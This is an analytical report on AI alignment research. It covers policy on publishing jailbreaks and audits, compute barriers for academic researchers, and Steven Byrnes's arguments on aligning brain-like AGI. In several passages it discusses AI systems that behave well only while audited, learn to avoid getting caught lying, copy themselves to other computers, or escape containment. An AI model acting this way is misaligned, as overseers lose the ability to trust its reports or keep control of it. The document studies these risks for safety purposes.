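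Material that shows how to attack a model is different, because an attacker can use a working jailbreak immediately, while a developer still has to build and install a defence. Ordinary software has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

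Developers who discover a weakness shared by many models could warn other developers privately and publish the details after those developers have had time to respond. This works less well for open-weight models, because developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic justified releasing Petri by arguing that no single organisation can check all the ways AI systems might fail. This is a good reason to publish training recipes, guard models and audit software, which all need many users to find their faults. It is a weaker reason to publish successful jailbreaks, detailed test questions about weapons, or versions of a model with the refusals removed. A developer that is unsure can wait and publish later, but it can't take back what it has already published.

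Waiting to release the material also delays access for everyone who would have used it well. One compromise is for the developer to give it first to people it trusts, as Anthropic did when it let UK AISI use Petri before the release. But a start-up with no reputation or contacts would struggle to get early access, even if it needed the material to test a medical assistant it was about to sell.

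## Whether cheap training would widen academic alignment research

Universities could be another source of open safety methods. Academic researchers publish most of what they find, so a start-up can use their work without contacts at a leading company. But few of them can afford to train large models. Many people expect cheaper training to bring more academics into alignment research, but that will happen only if the cost of compute is what keeps them out.

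### The compute divide

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models and focuses on the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers built about 81%. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from universities.

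Money is only part of the reason. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster takes dedicated engineers, while most PhD research is done by one person or a small team. Cheaper GPUs would not give universities those engineers, although cheaper training might mean fewer projects need a large cluster.

### What a university group can train

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for one project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use four for weeks. 85% had no budget to rent cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. The survey was small, and because it spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, researchers with complaints about compute may have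 been more likely to answer.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to train some well-known models on such hardware by timing a few training steps and extrapolating to the full run. They also tried combinations of techniques that save time or memory, which cut the training time of Pythia-1B on four A100s (the generation before the H100) from 41 days to 18.

| Pythia model | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s | Cost of the H100s at $2 an hour |
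|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 3 | 1 | $400 |
| 410 million | 12 | 3 | $1,200 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 4 | $1,500 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 | $5,800 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 | $12,300 |

The typical respondent could train only the smallest of these models, and someone with four A100s for a few weeks could train models of up to 1 billion parameters. A controlled experiment also needs at least two runs that differ in one respect, plus repeats to measure chance variation. At 6.9 billion parameters, the size O'Brien and colleagues used to test filtering pretraining data, three runs with a change and three without would cost about $74,000. If training became ten times cheaper, the six runs would cost about $7,400, and many more groups could do this kind of research.

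Khandelwal and colleagues give an example from computer vision of what happens when few groups can run controlled experiments. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, an influential model that links images and text, largely to the formula it was trained to minimise. About three years later, more careful comparisons showed that the formula mattered less than they had thought. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake about a safety method that only one company has been able to test.

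### University compute and funding in 2026

The typical academic project seems to use about as much hardware as it did in 2024. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. The median paper in 2025 reported hardware with a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s, up from 91 trillion in 2020. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. About half of the 2025 papers gave enough detail to calculate peak speed, and the sample includes company papers, which tend to report more hardware.

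Cheaper GPUs will not help a research group much if it can't win a grant, and funding has grown unevenly. Allen and Taufer cite a survey of US departments that offer PhDs in computing, in which median research spending rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the most recent year, spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 10th and 25th. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

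### Which questions need which models

Some alignment research doesn't require training a model. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is funding the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI.

A lot of experimental work needs only small models. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They tested whether LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, works as well as training the whole model. The study took 109 hours on rented gaming graphics cards and cost $88.60, including pilots and follow-ups but not the six authors' time.

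Because each run was cheap, the team could repeat most versions of the experiment 15 times. In the first comparison on one of the two architectures, full training beat LoRA by 2.1 percentage points. When the team used the same search to choose each method's learning rate and reran the comparison, the difference almost disappeared. A group that could afford only one run of each method might have published the first result as a real difference.

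Small models are also useful as model organisms, which researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced broad misalignment from narrow training data in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each fine-tuning run to produce this kind of misalignment took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200. At $2 an hour, each run would cost about $0.70 to $2.50, and a student could run dozens of variations in a week.

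Other questions need a model that is capable enough to show the behaviour and open enough for researchers to read its activations or retrain it. For example, researchers could cheaply train a natural language autoencoder to describe Gemma 3 27B's internal activity, but only because Google had already trained Gemma and released its weights for free. Most academic work on large models depends on such releases. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 6,500 papers and found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often. Only 13.3% of the papers focused on pretraining, so cheaper pretraining would directly affect a fairly small part of the field as it is now.

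A third group of questions can only be studied with the strongest systems. To study how people can oversee work they can't check themselves, researchers need a model that does such work. Evaluation awareness also seems most pronounced in leading models. For these questions, training costs often matter less than access to models and expert labour. In *TasteVal*, for example, the human experts' attempts cost at least about $146,000 in total.

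Academics can pay to use the strongest models, but they usually can't inspect their internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so, because they were working with Anthropic's own model. An outside group could have studied only the model's answers.

### Whether findings on small models hold on large ones

If results from small models applied to large ones, academics could do most alignment research on a few GPUs. Results do sometimes carry over. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers showed that a sparse autoencoder could find understandable features in a one-layer language model. It was unclear then whether the method would work on a commercial model, but the next year, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the company reported finding such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. Later tests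 have been less encouraging about how much these features help an auditor.

A small model would have been misleading for studying evaluation awareness. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually mistook standard Petri audits for real conversations, while four stronger models seldom did. A researcher who could afford to test only Haiku might have concluded that the audits were realistic enough.

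Tests on small models can also make a method look worse than it is. Inoculation prompting, a defence against emergent misalignment, was much weaker on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 32-billion-parameter one. Emergent misalignment appears even in very small models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between its strength and model size. Researchers can therefore use a small model to show that an effect exists, but they can't reliably predict from it how strong the effect will be in other models.

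Researchers usually deal with this by repeating an experiment at several model sizes to see whether the result changes. Cheaper training would help a lot. A group that can now compare models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters could add several larger ones, which would give it more evidence for predicting what happens at the next size up. It would still be hard to predict abilities that appear only in the strongest systems, such as recognising a well-made test.

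### Programmes that offer compute and money

The largest US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models from government agencies and more than 25 private partners. The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals prioritised projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing, interpretability and resistance to attacks. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, but that figure covers every subject, so it isn't a measure of how much safety research the programme produced.

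NAIRR is becoming permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will coordinate computing providers, run the website where researchers apply, and train users. For groups with little experience, help using the resource may matter as much as the GPUs. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used about three quarters of the computing time.

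The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which is specifically for alignment research, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and universities, non-profits and companies could all apply. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists salaries, cloud computing credits and help from expert researchers among the things a grant could cover. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, which could be difficult for a small organisation without savings.

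The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute has described £27 million as both the total available and the amount awarded. If it awarded the full amount, the average grant was about £450,000.

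The UK AI Security Institute originally planned to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in summer 2026. But according to the project's page, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can't easily take on a PhD student for several years when the programme funding the work may not run again.

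Companies also offer support, usually on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers working on open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's hosted training service. Suggested topics include emergent misalignment and safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If Tinker charged only what Ai2's compute costs, $50,000 would pay for about 150 runs like the supervised stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The true number is probably lower, but it would still be far more than most academic groups could otherwise afford.

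Fellowships can pay students, which computing credits can't do. Mace AI (2026) is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and ways of testing AI agents. The fellowship lasts one academic year and may be renewed. The non-profit Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme combines grants, computing and office space, but gives priority to people who want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

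### Whether cheaper training would lead to more alignment research

Academics take up new subjects when someone else pays to train the models. Google released its language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the total. Hao and colleagues found a larger change at eight conferences, where papers on large general-purpose models rose from about 2% of the total in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Meta released its Llama models in those years, but ChatGPT also made the subject popular, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from access to trained models.

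Both examples concern finished models that researchers could download, and most of the papers were not about safety. They suggest that releasing a good open-weight model may attract more academics than making training cheaper. The Alignment Project's 800 applications are more direct evidence that many people would do alignment research if they had more resources. But its grants also paid salaries, which applicants may have needed more than compute.

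When Georgetown University's CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, more of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success and as a limit on which projects they took on. More would also spend extra money on talent first. Academics and company researchers had similar concerns. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, presents the survey as a challenge to the popular view that compute is the main barrier. The survey is now several years old, and the dissatisfaction that Khandelwal and colleagues found in 2024 suggests that compute has become a bigger problem since. Researchers may also stop considering projects they could never afford, and so not think of compute as the obstacle.

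A rough budget supports CSET's finding. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days, and the median paper used four GPUs. The costs below assume a researcher costs $60,000 a year and the GPUs run continuously at $2 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 × $60,000 × 123/365 | $80,900 |
| GPUs | 4 × 123 × 24 hours × $2 | $23,600 |
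| **Total** | | **$104,500** |

Halving the price of compute would reduce the total by 11%, and free compute would reduce it by 23%. If the four people worked on the project only half the time, compute would make up 37% of the total. The saving from cheaper compute is therefore real, but it wouldn't pay for another researcher on a typical project. Cheaper compute would make much more difference to a group that wants to train models from scratch.

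AI agents could change this balance. In *TasteVal*, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 3% as much as an expert's. If agents did much of the work of designing and running experiments, compute would become a larger share of the budget, so cheaper compute would lead to more research. Someone would still have to choose good questions and check the agents' conclusions.

New researchers also need supervisors. The Alignment Project gave each shortlisted applicant an expert to work with for four weeks on the full proposal. A university with plenty of GPUs but nobody who knows the field would struggle to offer a student the same help. The number of experienced supervisors probably grows slowly, because people need some years of alignment research before they can teach it.

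Allen and Taufer argue that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellence, so researchers may reasonably study what can get funded instead of what they think matters most. This incentive could help alignment research when there is money for it, as in the Alignment Project's first round, and hurt it when a funding programme closes.

Researchers may have less reason to worry about using small models, since academics seem able to do influential work with a few GPUs. Chen and colleagues found that papers reporting ten times as much GPU capability ranked only about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after allowing for topic, year and other factors. The top fifth of papers by hardware had 84–90% of the reported GPU capability but only 27–32% of the citations. These figures exclude projects never started for lack of compute, and citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's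 value.

Cheaper training would also make capability research cheaper. Suppose a department runs 100 AI projects, five of them on alignment, and lower costs allow it to run 150. If the proportions stay the same, only two or three of the 50 extra projects will be on alignment. The extra compute might even favour capability research, since Chen and colleagues found that work on agents, programming and language modelling used the most powerful hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that public programmes direct compute towards work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety and interpretability. NAIRR's first call similarly gave priority to safety projects.

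Cheaper training would probably let existing alignment researchers run more and better experiments. It seems less likely to bring in many new researchers unless funders also pay for people. It would not necessarily close the gap with companies, which would benefit from the same lower prices. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, so about 17 months of that growth would offset a tenfold fall in price.

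The effect could be much larger if the cheaper method were a new way to build highly capable AI and its inventors published it. University groups could then train a strong system themselves, read its activations, and study problems that now require a leading company's cooperation. If the inventors kept the method secret, academics could still only query the strongest systems, without access to their internals.

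## Whether today's packages would fit a cheaply trained general AI of another design

If someone finds a much cheaper way to build highly capable AI, today's alignment tools might not work on the resulting systems. Nearly all the recipes, datasets and audits that small developers can download are for language models, and the new systems might learn differently.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that safely using an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns on similar principles to the human brain is an unsolved technical problem. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he adds that such a system might need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could train one.

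### The estimate of a very low training cost

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever become AGI, meaning AI that could, for instance, start a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, so some learning algorithm must make it possible. He thinks the algorithm is fairly simple, because the brain's design has to fit in the human genome. Nobody has found it yet, and he guesses that finding it will take 5 to 25 years.

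His estimate of the computing power, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), starts from Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. It multiplies the number of synapses (connections between neurons) by how often each one passes a signal and by the operations needed to imitate one signal:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 operation = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second

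Carlsmith's range goes up to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Byrnes treats 10¹⁴ as a generous upper limit, because a program that runs the brain's algorithm directly should need far less computing than one that simulates every neuron. An RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one such card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers have had about three years to improve the algorithm.

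Training might also be cheap. A 20-year-old engineer's brain has done only about 20 times as much computing as it will do in the next year of work. Byrnes's various remarks imply somewhat different training costs, given here for H100s running at 40% of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour:

| Basis | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of a brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second | 6 × 10²² | $90,000 |
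| A thousandth of the compute that trained GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | $29,000 |
| Two weeks on ten H100s | 5 × 10²¹ | $6,700 |

All three are below even the lowest of the EU's compute thresholds. They cover one final run, not the search for the algorithm.

Several people have objected to the estimate. One reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Jacob Cannell, who also writes on the subject, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 would not fit, though he stands by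 his overall estimate. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit.

Byrnes's biggest doubt about his estimate is that researchers might miss one of the brain's tricks and use more computing power to make up for it. If his estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, training would cost between $6.7 million and $90 million. Most small developers could not afford that, but a well-funded start-up could.

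### A system that learns from reward

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk magazine, summarises Byrnes's view that the brain consists of two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed from birth and supplies the rewards that shape this learning, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering subsystem as a reward function.

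The learning part would predict how much reward each situation leads to. A standard rule for updating such a prediction is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

- V(s) is the predicted future reward from the current situation, s, and V(s′) is the prediction for the next one.
- r is the reward the system has just received.
- γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- α sets the size of each correction.

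Suppose the system predicted 2, then received a reward of 1 and reached a situation with a predicted value of 3. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7, and the prediction rises by 0.1 × 1.7 to 2.17. The system chooses plans by these predictions, so it comes to pursue whatever has tended to bring reward. The predictions can be badly wrong for a plan it has never tried, such as copying itself to another computer. The reward function could correct the prediction afterwards, but the copy would already exist.

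*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that a language model acquires its behaviour very differently. Pretraining makes it write what a person would write in the same context, so it picks up human habits, including friendly ones, without any reward. In Byrnes's made-up illustration, the chance that a model gives a correct mathematical proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all post-training, so pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten in the increase.

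A brain-like system that watched someone queue for ice cream would learn that queueing gets people ice cream. It would join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. In the same way, it could learn how kind people behave without wanting to be kind.

### How each current method would fare

Preference training is designed for a model that can already behave well and needs only a small adjustment, and it penalises drifting far from that starting point. A brain-like system would have to learn all its behaviour from scratch through reward. Byrnes expects a reward model trained on human judgements to fail in such a system. It could penalise only the lies it detected, so the system might learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest. A language model that exploits a flaw in its reward model often produces harmless gibberish, but a system that plans well could exploit the same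 flaw competently.

Developers who use written constitutions assume that a model trained on a description of good behaviour will tend to act on it. A brain-like system might understand the text but treat it only as information about what people want. A developer could have a language model grade the system against the constitution, but the grader would miss well-hidden lies too.

Filtering the training data relies on a model learning most of what it will ever know before its release. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep changing its parameters as it works, so it could later look up or work out the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information given in a prompt, and a system that kept learning could also remember it.

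An automated audit tests a fixed model, on the assumption that users will get the same one. If a system keeps learning, a good result would apply only to the version tested. Repeating the audit would help, but the auditor would also have to keep learning. Byrnes argues that if the system had spent six months building a business, a weaker auditor could not judge one of its decisions without learning much of the same background. A system that had learned not to get caught might also behave well throughout the audit. Still, a developer could save a copy of the system and run it through the same simulated situation many times.

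Interpretability tools are probably the most likely to work on such a system, because they require only a neural network whose activations researchers can read. Published feature dictionaries would be useless for a new system, but a team could train its own. The team would have to keep checking the feature labels, since further learning could change what a feature means.

### What a fitting package would contain

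In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines the inventors of a brain-like AGI asking him what to write for the reward function, how to set up the training and how to test the result. His answers would make up the package.

The reward function would be a very small part of the program but would have a very large effect. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. If it were rewarded for losing instead of winning, it would become extremely good at losing. Byrnes guesses that the part of the human reward function behind compassion and norm-following would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Any small developer could copy that code for free, so almost all the cost would come from discovering it. But the code would have to connect to concepts that the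 system had learned for itself, such as another person's feelings, and finding those concepts might take new work for each system.

Byrnes's main idea is to adapt two human drives. The first rewards the system when it believes that someone else is happy. On its own, this could lead a powerful system to keep everyone permanently drugged. The second rewards it for being someone others would approve of, which could encourage honesty and respect for other people's wishes, but also flattery and manipulation. He thinks some balance between the two might work but doesn't know what it is. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that such rewards should depend partly on what the system is thinking, because a reward based only on visible behaviour would be the same for honesty and successful deception.

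The training environment might include many videos of people as well as live conversations, and the developer could choose whose approval counts. The developer would have to test the system throughout learning, for example by checking whether it cheats when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

Research on reward functions offers some useful parts for an alignment package, mostly for narrower tasks. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on a method that treats the written reward function as a possibly flawed clue to what the designer wanted, so the system can tell when not to trust it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* offers eight simple checks for reward functions and reports flaws in nearly all the published ones it could test. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes that experts typically design such functions by ad hoc trial and error. None of this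 comes close to a package for general AI. Byrnes currently favours building an AGI that wants to find out the truth about the risks and tell people their options, but writes that he expects this plan to fail.

### Whether cheap testing would be enough

Low training costs would let a small team try many reward functions. At the prices above, 50 complete runs would cost between $335,000 and $4.5 million. The lower figure is about a tenth of what Ai2 spent on compute to find its post-training recipe. The team could also repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

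Byrnes agrees that experiments would be fast but thinks there may be little time to learn from them. He expects brain-like systems to be unimpressive until shortly before they become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. That change might take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two years, and it might even happen within a single training run. Tests on the weaker systems might not reveal what a much stronger one would do with options that the weaker ones never had.

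Cheap training would also help careless developers as much as careful ones, and competitors could catch up within a year or two, perhaps within months. A careful developer with a secret method and a large lead could use that lead for testing, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best.

### The case that present tools will carry over

Most alignment researchers expect future systems to develop out of language models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of them, replied to both of Byrnes's essays. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that RLHF, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted models should transfer to a different kind of machine learning system. He also expects developers to combine any new design with language models.

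In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues that weaker and less efficient versions of such an AI would come first. He expects someone to automate much of AI research on a large computing cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He estimates that a system like AlphaZero needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one at the board game Go. If general AI follows a similar path, large companies would probably build the first versions and could adapt the safety tools before small developers needed them.

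*How hard a problem is alignment?* is also more hopeful than Byrnes, mainly because of how language models behave and how much progress researchers have made in aligning them. But it guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done.

Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about language models, and he does not want to discourage people from preparing for superintelligent ones. But he thinks that if language models do become AGI, they will probably do so through much more reinforcement learning and lose much of the good behaviour they learned from human text. Preference training and constitutions could then stop fitting language models too.

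### If one failure is enough

Suppose that researchers find a sound method and publish it, and that 99% of developers use it. For most safety measures, this would be an excellent result. But if a single misaligned system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, what matters is the chance that every developer uses the method. With 100 developers who decide independently, this is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

There is therefore a 63% chance that at least one leaves it out. The table shows the chance that all of them use it for other numbers of developers:

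| Chance that each developer uses the method | 10 developers | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance that all of Byrnes's tens of thousands of groups would use the method is lower than the chances in the last column. Developers also have to apply the method correctly. If each of 100 developers has a 99% chance of using it and then a 99% chance of applying it correctly, the chance that all succeed falls to 13%.

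Real developers would not decide independently. If 90 of the 100 used one training service that applied the method for all of them, only 11 independent decisions would remain, and the chance of full adoption would rise to 90%. But a fault in that service would affect all 90 developers. Competition could also make everyone less careful. If each developer's chance of using the method fell from 99% to 95%, and they decided independently, the chance that all 100 would use it would be 0.6%.

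The result also changes if other people can contain a failure. If q is the chance that a developer who skips the method causes a disaster nobody can stop, the chance of avoiding one is:

(1 − 0.01 × q)¹⁰⁰

This is the original 37% with q at 1, 90% with q at 0.1, and 99% with q at 0.01. Many developers who skipped the method would probably never build anything dangerous, which also lowers q. Byrnes doubts that containment would work against a superintelligence, because it could exploit opportunities and weaknesses that no earlier system could. He therefore thinks one developer's success would not be enough unless its AGI also helped protect the world from other developers' AGIs. If progress is as gradual as Greenblatt expects, people would have more time to secure computers and build other defences before the most dangerous systems appeared, so a low q would be more plausible.
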